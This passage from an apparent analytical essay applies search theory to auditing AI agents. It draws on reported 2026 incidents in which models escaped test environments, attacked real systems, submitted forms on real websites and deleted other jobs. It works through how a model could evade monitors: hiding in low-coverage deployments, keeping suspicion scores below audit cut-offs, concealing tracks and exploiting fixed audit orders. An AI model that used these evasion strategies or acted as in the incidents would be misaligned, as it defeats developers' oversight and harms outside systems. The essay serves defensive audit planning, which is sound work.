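At such low coverage, a better monitor hardly helps. A monitor that recognises half of the bad trajectories it reads, and reads 0.2 per cent of all trajectories, has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching any given bad one. A perfect monitor would raise that chance to 0.2 per cent, while reading ten times as many trajectories with the original monitor would raise it to 1 per cent. Low coverage also delays discovery. If one bad trajectory occurs each month, a monitor that reads 0.2 per cent of trajectories will take an average of 500 months, or more than 40 years, to read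 its first bad one.

Low coverage can be correct, because Koopman's rule assigns no time to a cell where even the first hour is worth less than an hour elsewhere. But a developer can also neglect a cell because its prior for that cell was wrong, or because nobody knew the cell existed. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their reviews in 2026 to tell some of these cases apart.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

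In March 2026 OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitor's coverage. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, which left about 46 conversations a week for people to review. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI reserves for rare misconduct such as coherent scheming.

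Coverage this high is weak evidence of where OpenAI expected to find misconduct within the coding work. When a model can read a trajectory for a few cents, it is worth checking even those that are very unlikely to contain misconduct. The company's choice of surface, meaning a kind of activity that it monitors as a unit, is better evidence of its prior. Coding agents run commands and change software that the company relies on, so misconduct there could do real damage. OpenAI knew that a small remainder went unmonitored and said it was working to close the gap.

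With nearly full coverage, the main limit is how well the monitor detects misconduct. If it catches half of the most serious cases, it has a 6 per cent chance of missing four out of four. If it catches one in ten, it has a 5 per cent chance of missing 28 out of 28. The count of zero therefore rules out frequent scheming of a kind the monitor can detect, but it is weaker evidence against a handful of cases.

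OpenAI has some evidence about how well its monitor recognizes misconduct. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. If employees had reported 20 cases, flagging all of them would imply a catch rate above 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That rate would apply only to misconduct that employees notice, which may also be the easiest kind for a monitor to detect.

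The coverage figure also applies only to internal coding work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have missed it even with complete coverage of internal coding work.

### Anthropic's coverage by surface

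Anthropic reads different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's second report on the risks of its models, lists the rates. The table adds the chance that a monitor reads at least one of four bad items, and the number of bad items needed for an even chance of reading at least one.

| Internal traffic | Share read | At least one of four | Needed for an even chance |
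|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from common coding agents | 25% | 68% | 3 |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 19% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.8% | About 350 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.08% | About 3,500 |

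Two monitors do this reading. One has access only to what the model wrote, and the other also has access to what the model was given. A second stage then filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. People read about 50 trajectories a week, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI's figure is similar, at 46 alerts a week, although many of those came from staged attacks. At both companies, automated systems choose which cases people review.

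According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred on the surface sampled at 0.2 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

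In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) counts seven runs in the four incidents, because one incident consisted of four runs against the same target. If the monitor sampled whole runs at a rate of 0.2 per cent, it had a 1.4 per cent chance of reading at least one of the seven, so routine monitoring was unlikely to find them.

The answer changes if the monitor samples individual responses, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and produced many responses to sample. Suppose a run contains 100 responses that would each look wrong to a reader who saw nothing else. A monitor that samples 0.2 per cent of responses has an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of them, and a 75 per cent chance of reading at least one across seven such runs. A sampling rate therefore means little unless the developer also states what the monitor samples.

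### What prior do these rates imply?

Koopman's rule can also be used in reverse, to work out what a developer would have to believe for its division of effort to be the best one. Suppose two surfaces have the same amount of traffic and the same cost per reading, and a monitor reads 25 per cent of the first and 0.2 per cent of the second. Suppose also that a problem on either surface would produce 20 bad trajectories. After reading a quarter of the first surface, the monitor would almost certainly have found at least one of them, so further readings there are worth very little. They are worth as much as further readings on the second surface only if the problem is about 230 times as likely to be on the first, or would do about 230 times as much harm there.

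If a problem would produce only five bad trajectories, a ratio of about three is enough. Readers therefore cannot infer a developer's prior from sampling rates alone, because either a modest or an enormous difference in suspicion can justify the same rates.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic observes that a test range containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. That is a reasonable basis for a low prior if the range is sealed, but in these tests a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left internet access open.

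The prior therefore depended on a premise that a transcript reviewer would not normally check. Suppose a developer is 99 per cent sure that its test environment is sealed, and that if it is open, one run in 20,000 attacks a real system. An open environment would produce about seven attacks over 141,000 runs. The chance that at least one attack has occurred is therefore about 1 per cent, almost exactly the chance that the environment is open.

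A developer with these beliefs should test the connection before reading any transcripts. An engineer who can test it conclusively in an hour has a 1 per cent chance of finding the fault. Auditors who spend the hour reading six random transcripts have about three chances in a million of opening one that contains an attack. They might notice harmless signs of internet access in other transcripts, so the true gap is smaller, but it would have to shrink by a factor of thousands before reading transcripts first became the better choice. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access before the evaluations would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

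The cost of automated review does not explain the low coverage either. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The company knew about this traffic and had chosen to sample some of it, so the error seems to have been setting too low a prior probability of finding incidents there, rather than leaving the traffic out of the search.

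### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

The 141,006 evaluation runs in Anthropic's first search were an efficient place to start. They amounted to about 0.03 per cent of the 481 million transcripts the company later screened, yet they contained six of the seven bad runs. Misconduct occurred in about one in 23,500 runs in the first search and one in 69 million transcripts in the second.

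The first search missed the seventh run because Anthropic, to save time, had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent did not find them all. The missing transcripts received no review effort because nobody knew they belonged in the search, not because they had a low prior.

A searcher who finds a case outside the map should trust the rest of the map less. Anthropic responded by casting what it calls an intentionally wide net. It included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. Most of these had a low prior probability of containing a case, but the first stage of the search required little enough effort that Anthropic could include them.

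That first stage checked for signs of internet access and passed on only 1.9 per cent of the transcripts, so the search's coverage depends on the kind of misconduct. For attacks over the internet, the search covered all 481 million transcripts, to the extent that the first stage could detect the signs. For misconduct that leaves no such signs, such as sabotaging a test result, only the 9.2 million transcripts passed to Claude received any real review, and Anthropic was not looking for sabotage there.

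The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test of its catch rate. At 95 per cent confidence, this result is compatible with a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents. The test was also easier than a real search because Anthropic designed the search after studying those incidents.

The lack of other cases as severe did not rule out milder ones. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe and said they had minimal real-world effects. The number of incidents depends on the minimum severity counted, so a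 developer that reports a count should also report that threshold.

### The contractor conversations

Another gap involved misuse by people rather than misconduct by a model, but it poses the same search problem. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

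A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. The conversations themselves survived, and once Anthropic knew about the gap it could search them. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in those eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
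|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

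The division of human effort makes sense if the staff thought misuse was most likely among the 62. Red-teamers have a legitimate reason to ask harmful questions, so a flag on one of their transcripts is weaker evidence of misuse, though still some evidence. If the 30 readings came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and all were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse at 95 per cent confidence. Reading the rest would have taken about 58 more hours at ten minutes each. Leaving the 757 unread would imply a prior close to zero for misuse by Anthropic's own staff.

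The earlier lack of review was not a judgement of this kind, because Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) had not considered the feedback platforms as a risk surface, so they had no prior. That report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company revised that past rating to low and concluded that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". This update was in the right direction, because overlooking one surface is also evidence that the developer's way of identifying surfaces may miss others.

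Auditors can search later only if the records exist. ai.rud.is describes another case from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither that employee's use of AI nor the agents that the first agent started were monitored. One of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs and was discovered because of the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An auditor who keeps logs on a surface with a low prior can decide later whether to review it, and logging uses little of the auditing budget.

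### The cases nobody has found

Routine review found none of the four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic looked for the first three because of OpenAI's disclosure, and came across the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents had not detected the activity when Anthropic reached them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In a letter to the company, the office of US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nothing in its response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

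That objection is fair for Anthropic's coverage at the time, but the number of undiscovered incidents is unknown. Dividing the number of cases found by the catch rate would estimate the total only if the developer knew the catch rate and had searched every surface where cases could occur.

As with the two deployments compared earlier, incident counts alone are not enough to determine which company is safer. Anthropic may have disclosed many failures because it had more of them, searched more or was more willing to publish what it found.

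Low coverage does not make monitoring worthless. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present across a broad range of situations, partly because the company would have noticed it. thezvi replies that Anthropic did not notice real attacks among 141,006 runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

Both can be right, because sampling is much better at finding common behaviour than rare behaviour. A sample of 0.2 per cent of those runs contains about 282. If Claude had attacked real systems in one run out of 100, there would have been a 94 per cent chance that the sample included an attack. At the rate Anthropic found in those runs, the chance was 1.2 per cent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread misbehaviour, provided the monitor can recognise it. It gives almost no evidence about misconduct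 that needs unusual circumstances, which the August report treats as a separate risk. Anthropic rates the expected harm from that risk as low, but with less confidence.

The incidents led the company to raise its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". These ratings concern the chance of a catastrophe, so an auditor should not treat either report as a set of priors for choosing which surface to search next.

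### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting them, it built a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to its training environments and extended its monitoring of completed work to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

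These changes raise coverage on the surfaces where the incidents occurred, and the live classifier can also prevent harm that a later audit could only discover. When Anthropic tested the new systems on the old incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The new monitors that read transcripts afterwards caught all but one of the incidents, so even full coverage would not have guaranteed finding every case.

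Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor every run continuously. It also asks them to seal the test environment from the internet by default and to verify the seal before each evaluation. By the earlier calculation, that check may be worth more than reading thousands of transcripts.

A developer that has just found misconduct on one surface may put too much of its new effort there, when the next case could be on a surface that still has little coverage. thezvi suggests giving every output at least a small random chance of review. This minimum would help find common problems on any surface. But if the chance were 0.02 per cent, there would have to be about 3,500 bad trajectories for reviewers to have an even chance of reading one, so finding rare cases takes a monitor cheap enough to run on nearly every output.

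Even a universal minimum applies only to activity that the developer has recorded. The August report, in a passage quoted by thezvi, includes a goal that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". The company plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them by the time its models can largely automate AI research. Central logs would make it harder for a set of transcripts to be left out of a search unnoticed.

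Outside reviewers can also check the map if they have access to more than the developer's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on the August report alone, so they could test its reasoning but added no coverage. A separate agreement, signed by September, gives METR wide access to staff and transcripts for an initial eight weeks. The transcripts include some from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look in places that Anthropic did not choose.

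## When the target chooses where to hide

In the three-deployment example, Koopman's plan gives reviewers a 0.588 chance of finding the misconduct but allocates no time to the third deployment. That figure holds only if the target does not react. A model that could work out the plan would misbehave in the third deployment, and the reviewers would find nothing. Splitting their two hours evenly would give them a 0.487 chance of finding the misconduct, whichever deployment the model chose.

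In a search game, the target, called the hider, knows the searcher's method but cannot predict the result of a random draw. The game is zero-sum, so the searcher wants the minimax allocation, the division of effort that gives the best result when the hider chooses the hiding place that is worst for the searcher.

### The best guarantee for a fixed budget

Suppose reviewers have Z hours and detect misconduct in cell i at a rate of aᵢ per hour. After zᵢ hours there, they miss it with probability e^(−aᵢzᵢ), and the hider picks the cell where this probability is highest. If one cell has a higher miss probability than the rest, the reviewers can improve their guarantee by moving a few minutes to it from the other cells. In the best plan, then, aᵢzᵢ equals the same number k in every cell. This gives zᵢ = k/aᵢ, so the hours are proportional to 1/aᵢ. Because the hours add up to Z,

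k = Z ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ),

and the reviewers find the misconduct with probability 1 − e^(−k) wherever it is.

When all the rates are equal, this is the even split. With unequal rates, an even split leaves a weak spot. For three deployments and two hours:

| Detection rate per hour | Even split: minutes | Even split: chance of finding it | Minimax: minutes | Minimax: chance of finding it |
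|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 74% | 17 | 44% |
| 1 | 40 | 49% | 34 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 28% | 69 | 44% |

The minimax plan needs only the detection rates, not a prior. It puts more than half the time where misconduct is hardest to find. Koopman's rule gives the same allocation when the priors are proportional to 1/aᵢ, which here means 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If a hider picks a deployment at random with those probabilities, the reviewers have at most a 44 per cent chance of finding the misconduct however they divide their time, so no plan can guarantee more.

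If auditors have time for only one audit, they have to choose at random where to look, since a hider who knew the place would avoid it. Hohzaki gives the solution for a searcher who looks once and receives a reward αᵢ for finding the target in cell i. Both players should choose cell i with probability proportional to 1/αᵢ, which gives the searcher an average reward of 1 ÷ (1/α₁ + … + 1/αₙ). For an audit, αᵢ can be the chance that one look at the right cell finds the misconduct. If these chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the auditors should pick the three cells 18, 27 and 55 per cent of the time, and will find the misconduct 16 per cent of the time.

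Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, extend this to a hider who places several items in locations with limited capacity and a seeker who inspects several locations at once, trying to leave as few items undetected as possible. They show that the players need only calculate each location's probability of inspection and expected number of items. A second calculation turns those figures into a randomised schedule that an agency could follow from day to day. Bahamondes and Dahan mention recounts to detect election fraud as one application.

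Suppose the auditor in the example can now inspect two of the three cells each week. Equalising the chances of detection would mean inspecting the third cell with probability 1.09, which is impossible. The auditor should instead inspect it every week and split the other inspection between the first two. This guarantees a 30 per cent chance of detection. No schedule can raise that figure, because a single audit of the third cell succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. To raise it, the developer would need a better way of auditing that cell.

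### Searching until the target is found

A developer that knows misconduct occurred may keep looking until it finds the misconduct. The classical search game, which Lidbetter traces to a 1963 paper by Bram, covers this case. A look in cell i takes time tᵢ and detects a target hidden there with probability qᵢ, which is 1 minus the overlook probability. The searcher wants to minimise the average time to detection, and the hider wants to maximise it.

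If the searcher knows the hider's probabilities pᵢ, the best reply is Blackwell's rule, which is to always look in the cell with the highest search index, pᵢqᵢ/tᵢ. A natural strategy for the hider is to make all these indices equal at the start, so that the searcher has no reason to prefer any cell. To do this, the hider chooses cell i with probability proportional to tᵢ/qᵢ, the average time needed to find a target hidden there by searching only that cell.

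The three trajectories A, B and C from the section on budgets have reading times of 2, 1 and 0.5 hours and overlook probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. Their ratios tᵢ/qᵢ are therefore 3.33, 1.25 and 1, so the rule puts the misconduct in A 60 per cent of the time, in B 22 per cent and in C 18 per cent.

That turns out to be the hider's best strategy in this case. The searcher's best strategy is to begin with A, C, B about 63 per cent of the time, with A, B, C about 19 per cent and with C, A, B about 17 per cent. After those three readings the order no longer needs any randomness, and continues C, A, C, B, A and so on. The table compares this strategy with the best order for someone who trusts the original priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

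| Where the misconduct is | Best order for the priors | Best strategy in the game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| B | 2.6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| C | 3.9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average, if the priors are right | 4.3 hours | 4.5 hours |

In this example, protecting against a hider takes about a quarter of an hour longer if the priors were right, but saves nearly an hour if the hider always uses A.

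The searcher chooses from infinitely many endless sequences of looks, so it was not obvious that a best strategy always exists. Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2022), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, proved that one does for any number of cells and any search times. They describe each sequence by a list of n numbers, which are its average times to find the target in each of the n cells. Mixing sequences at random averages their lists. The hard part is showing that the searcher can reach the best average rather than only approach it. They prove this first in a modified game with fewer sequences, then show that the result also holds in the original game.

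Their proof also shows that the hider's best strategy gives every cell a positive probability. If the hider never used a cell, the searcher would never look there, and a hider who moved to it would never be found. The searcher's best strategy takes the same average time whichever cell holds the target, and it mixes at most n search sequences. Each sequence is a best reply to the hider's strategy and breaks ties between cells using a fixed order of preference. There are only n! such orders, so anyone who knows the hider's best strategy can find the searcher's by solving a finite problem.

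Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, give simple bounds on the average search time when both sides play optimally. It is at least the largest tᵢ/qᵢ, because the hider could choose that cell and the searcher would need that long on average even if told where to look. It is at most the sum of all the tᵢ/qᵢ, which is the average time in a version of the game where the hider may move after every failed look, an option that can only help the hider. For the three trajectories, the bounds are 3.3 and 5.6 hours.

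The upper bound may be more useful for a model that is still running because, unlike a finished trajectory, the model could choose a new deployment for its next misdeed if it learns that an audit found nothing. The searcher then learns nothing from failed looks. With ten identical deployments, one-hour looks and a detection probability of 0.8, it takes 8 hours on average to find a fixed hider and 12.5 to find a moving one.

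### How good is the hiding rule?

The rule pᵢ ∝ tᵢ/qᵢ is the hider's best strategy when the detection probabilities are equal, even if the search times differ. Lidbetter explains that after a searcher has looked once in every cell without success, the probabilities are the same as they were at the start.

The rule can fail when detection probabilities are unequal. In one of Lidbetter's examples, there are two cells, and a look in either takes one hour. If the target is there, a look finds it with probability 1/2 in the first cell and 15/16 in the second. Under the rule, the hider uses the first cell with probability 0.65. Every best reply to this takes at least 2.53 hours on average if the target is in the first cell and at most 2.33 if it is in the second, so the hider should use the first cell more often. The best probability is 0.79, but it increases the average search time only from 2.46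 to 2.49 hours. In 1978, Roberts and Gittins studied two cells with equal search times whose overlook probabilities satisfy (1 − q₁)ˢ = (1 − q₂)ˢ⁺¹ for some positive whole number s. They proved that the rule is best exactly when s is 12 or less.

Clarkson and Lin tested the rule on thousands of random games with detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. It was exactly right in 43 per cent of games with two cells and 7 per cent of games with five. But in 95 per cent of games, following it shortened the search by less than 1.8 per cent compared with the hider's best strategy.

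They attribute the errors to what the searcher learns from a failed look. The rule compares how quickly a look succeeds, qᵢ/tᵢ, but ignores how much the searcher learns from a failure per unit of time, which they measure by −ln(1 − qᵢ)/tᵢ. This is the same quantity that ranked technologies for a fixed budget. A hider should avoid cells where failures are informative, because they help the searcher choose better later. In a further 5,000 two-cell games, the rule was wrong in 3,049, and in 3,001 of those the hider should have used the cell with less informative failures more often.

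An auditor without a usable prior could therefore use a cautious one proportional to tᵢ/qᵢ. It requires only search times and detection probabilities, which the auditor can measure with planted cases, and it is close to the worst prior a hider could arrange.

### When one fixed order is enough

Randomising the order of looks gains little in the example with three trajectories. If the reviewer always began with A, C, B, the worst-case average would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6 hours. In *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) asked when a fixed order does exactly as well as the best random mixture. They point out that random actions are hard to justify to decision makers when lives may be at stake, and that a searcher who drew an unlucky order may second-guess it.

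For cells with equal search times and the same detection probability q, they found that a fixed order is enough if q is at most one half and never enough if q is higher. If the search times differ, a fixed order is still enough when q is at most 1/n.

To see why, suppose there are two deployments, a look takes an hour and q is one half. The auditor looks in the second deployment, then the first, and from then on alternates, starting with the first. The second deployment is searched first, but the first deployment comes earlier in every later round. These differences cancel, so the search takes 3.5 hours on average whichever deployment holds the target.

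If q is 0.8, the first look is so likely to succeed that later rounds cannot offset the advantage of starting with one deployment. The same kind of plan then takes 1.7 hours on average if the misconduct is in the deployment checked first and 2.3 if it is in the other. An auditor who tosses a coin to decide where to start, and then alternates, takes an average of 2.0 hours in both cases. Randomizing therefore matters more when an audit rarely misses misconduct.

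Knowing a fixed order of this kind doesn't help a hider who cannot move once the search has begun. But a hider who can move between looks would stay out of the next cell on the list, so auditors of a model that is still running need fresh random choices each time. With completed trajectories, they can draw their sample after the records are closed, when the model can no longer respond.

A fixed order also assumes that the auditor will eventually search every cell. A developer that can read only 400 of two million trajectories cannot do that, and any fixed list of 400 leaves all the others as safe places to hide.

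### When some hiding places are more harmful

So far the hider has cared only about escaping detection. Now suppose it wants to do as much harm as possible. Undetected misconduct in cell i does harm vᵢ, and detection prevents all of it. If reviewers spend zᵢ hours on cell i, the expected harm from misconduct there is vᵢe^(−aᵢzᵢ). The hider chooses the cell where this is largest, so the reviewers should divide their hours to make that largest value, M, as small as possible.

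Every cell that receives hours must end up at the same level M, for the same reason as before. Setting vᵢe^(−aᵢzᵢ) = M and solving for the hours gives

zᵢ = (1/aᵢ) ln(vᵢ/M), or zero where that is negative.

The reviewers then find the M at which the hours add up to the budget. They spend no time on cells where even undetected misconduct would do less harm than M.

Suppose the harms are 6, 3 and 1 in the three deployments, the detection rate is 1 per hour and there are two hours to divide. The best plan spends 1.35 hours on the first deployment, 0.65 on the second and none on the third, which limits the worst-case expected harm to 1.56. An even split would leave a worst case of 3.08, in the first deployment. The hider's best strategy is to choose between the first two with equal probability. The third can be left unwatched because the harm there cannot exceed 1, which is below the plan's worst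 case.

These are the same hours that Koopman's rule gave for priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When detection rates are equal, the formula is Koopman's with harm in place of the prior. In this case, a developer is right to search most where misconduct would do the most damage and to ignore where it is likely.

The two formulas differ when the detection rates differ. Koopman's rule has pᵢaᵢ inside the logarithm because it is based on the gain from the next hour, while the harm formula has only vᵢ because it is based on what is left undetected. If the rate in the first deployment falls to 0.5, Koopman's plan for the original priors hardly changes, giving that deployment 1.33 hours. The harm-weighted plan raises that deployment's share to 1.80 hours, since the hider would otherwise exploit the lower rate.

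The developer must now estimate harm instead of priors, which is also hard when the misconduct has never happened. But unlike priors, which depend on what the model is inclined to do, harm depends on facts that the developer controls and can inspect, such as which systems an agent can reach and what it has permission to change.

### Suspicion scores that the model can lower

A model can also hide misconduct within a range of suspicion scores. Many review policies audit every trajectory that scores above a cut-off and none below it, so if the model can keep its score below the cut-off, its misconduct will never be audited. Auditing some low-scoring trajectories at random creates a chance of catching it, but how much this helps depends on how many such trajectories there are.

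The developer with two million trajectories and 400 audits had a 12 per cent chance of finding a single bad trajectory by reading the highest scores. Now suppose it reserves some audits for a random sample of the trajectories below the cut-off:

| Audits chosen at random | One bad trajectory, score not lowered | One bad trajectory, score lowered | 10,000 bad trajectories, scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
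| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10.8% | 0.0016% | 15% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.004% | 33% |
| 400 | 0.016% | 0.016% | 80% |

Reserving a tenth of the audits lowers the chance of detection by 1.2 percentage points if the probability is spread evenly over the top 400, and by less if it is concentrated in the highest of those scores. In return, the developer gets a fair chance of noticing evasion on a massive scale and almost no chance of catching a single act. A developer following strict minimax reasoning would choose the last row. If the model can give any trajectory any score, the scores carry no information, and the best guarantee comes from ignoring the monitor. That would reduce the chance of detection from 12 per cent to 0.016 per cent in exchange for a nearly worthless guarantee.

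Random audits are much more useful in a small, important deployment. If the deployment produces 5,000 trajectories a month and the developer chooses 100 of its 400 monthly audits at random, each evasive act has a 1.7 per cent chance of being caught. A model that misbehaved there once a month would have a 19 per cent chance of being caught within a year. Choosing all 400 at random would raise this to 55 per cent.

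How far the model can lower its score also matters. A model might be able to avoid the most suspicious commands but still look unusual. If it can only get into a band of 20,000 trajectories just below the cut-off, 40 random audits within that band have a 0.16 per cent chance of catching it, 100 times as high as when the developer spreads them over everything. A developer could estimate how low the model can get by instructing it, in staged tests, to do something forbidden while keeping its score low, and recording the scores. The developer could then reduce the audit rate gradually as the score falls, instead of dropping it to zero at the cut-off.

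One good defence of the fixed cut-off is that the model may have to do less harm to stay below it. Suppose misconduct in the top band of 2,000 trajectories could do 10 units of harm and misconduct below it only 1. Using all 400 audits at random within the top band reduces the expected harm there to 8.4 units, still far above 1, so the harm-weighted rule assigns no audits below the cut-off. If low-scoring misconduct could do 9 units of harm, 250 audits would reduce the expected harm in the top band to 9 as well. The other 150 would make almost no difference, because the low band is so large. In that case, the developer would do better to improve the monitor or restrict what the agents can do.

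A model may also be unable to choose where its misconduct happens but able to cover its tracks afterwards. Hohzaki describes a game of this kind, published by Croucher in 1975. The target lies in cell i with a known probability pᵢ. The searcher spends xᵢ there, and a protector who spends yᵢ on concealment multiplies the chance of detection by e^(−μᵢyᵢ), which gives

pᵢ(1 − e^(−λᵢxᵢ))e^(−μᵢyᵢ).

Suppose the priors for three deployments are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every λᵢ and μᵢ is 1, the reviewers have two hours, and the model has one unit of effort for concealment. The model uses most of it in the first deployment, where detection is most likely. The reviewers' best plan is then to spend 59 minutes on each of the first two deployments and two minutes on the third, which succeeds with probability 0.325. Koopman's original plan would succeed with probability 0.307. Concealment lowers the chance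 of success more here than a poor division of effort does, and the new plan recovers only a little of that loss.

Hohzaki notes that few studies of search games include false alarms. None of the games above allows for a model that could trigger harmless alerts to use up reviewers' time.

### What robustness costs

The obvious objection to minimax planning is that the target may not be choosing where to hide. An agent that misreads its instructions will do so wherever they are unclear, whether or not auditors are looking. Hours spent auditing a deployment where such errors are unlikely are then mostly wasted, and a developer that knows the prior probabilities should use them to divide its hours.

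Lidbetter and Lin similarly consider the total cost of the search a reasonable measure when the hider is an adversary, but regret a better one when the hider is Nature. Regret is the shortfall from what a searcher who knew the location could achieve. In the example with detection rates of 2, 1 and 0.5, a reviewer who knew the right deployment would succeed with probability 0.98, 0.86 or 0.63 respectively. The plan that minimises the largest regret spends 43 minutes on the slowest deployment, compared with 69 in the minimax plan. This gives only a 30 per cent chance of success there, which is acceptable by this measure because even a reviewer who knew where to look would have only a 63 per cent chance.

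However, a developer usually does not know whether it faces an adversary. It can put a probability on the possibility and plan for both. Let w be the chance that the model knows the plan and picks the best hiding place, and suppose that otherwise the original priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 apply. With a detection rate of 1 and two hours, the best plans are:

| Chance that the model adapts | Hours in each deployment | Success if it does not adapt | Success if it does |
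|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.35, 0.65, 0 | 0.588 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.25, 0.55, 0.20 | 0.573 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 1.08, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.543 | 0.37 |
| 44% or more | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.487 | 0.487 |

Moving twelve minutes from Koopman's plan to the third deployment lowers the chance of detection by 1.5 percentage points if the target cannot react, but gives an 18 per cent chance of catching a model that can react and would otherwise be certain to escape. The resulting plan is almost the same as dividing the hours in proportion to the priors, and it is close to the best plan for someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the target can react.

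Hohzaki describes a precedent for this kind of planning in Powell's 2007 work on defending sites against both terrorists, who choose their targets, and disasters, which do not. Powell's defender can also spend money on intelligence or border security, which helps protect every site at once. For an AI developer, better logging might be the equivalent.

A second reply is that misconduct can move away from the auditors without anyone intending it. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, with 60 appearing in the first deployment, 30 in the second and 10 in the third, and that training removes every habit the auditors find. If the auditors repeat Koopman's two-hour plan four times, between 12 and 13 habits would remain on average, ten of them in the third deployment. To an outsider, the model would seem to have learned to misbehave where nobody was watching. Splitting the time evenly in each round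 would leave about seven habits.

This is a reason to keep revising the plan more than a reason to adopt minimax. If the auditors recalculate Koopman's plan after each round, using the habits they expect to remain, only about five and a half habits are left, spread equally over the three deployments. The even split is better than a plan that never changes but worse than one revised after each round.

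A full guarantee also gives up much more of the chance of detection as the number of hiding places grows. In the earlier example, where one deployment had a prior of 0.5 and a thousand others shared the rest, two hours of review under Koopman's plan had a 43 per cent chance of finding the misconduct. Splitting those hours evenly over all 1,001 deployments guarantees a 0.2 per cent chance. Minimax planning is therefore practical for a handful of deployments, or for a few surfaces where misconduct would do serious harm, but close to useless for individual trajectories. A developer can reduce the number of hiding places by removing permissions, so that fewer deployments let the model do anything worth hiding.

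There is little evidence on whether real hiders behave as the theory assumes. Hohzaki mentions a 2009 simulation in which human operators played a game that begins when the searcher glimpses the target's position, and their results agreed well with the theory. We can't assume that an AI model would play as well or have the goals the theory assigns to a hider. A model trying to finish its task rather than do harm might pass up the best hiding place because its work was elsewhere. In all of these games the hider has to hide somewhere, whereas a model facing penalties or an announced audit policy might not misbehave at all.

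## Announced audits and deterrence

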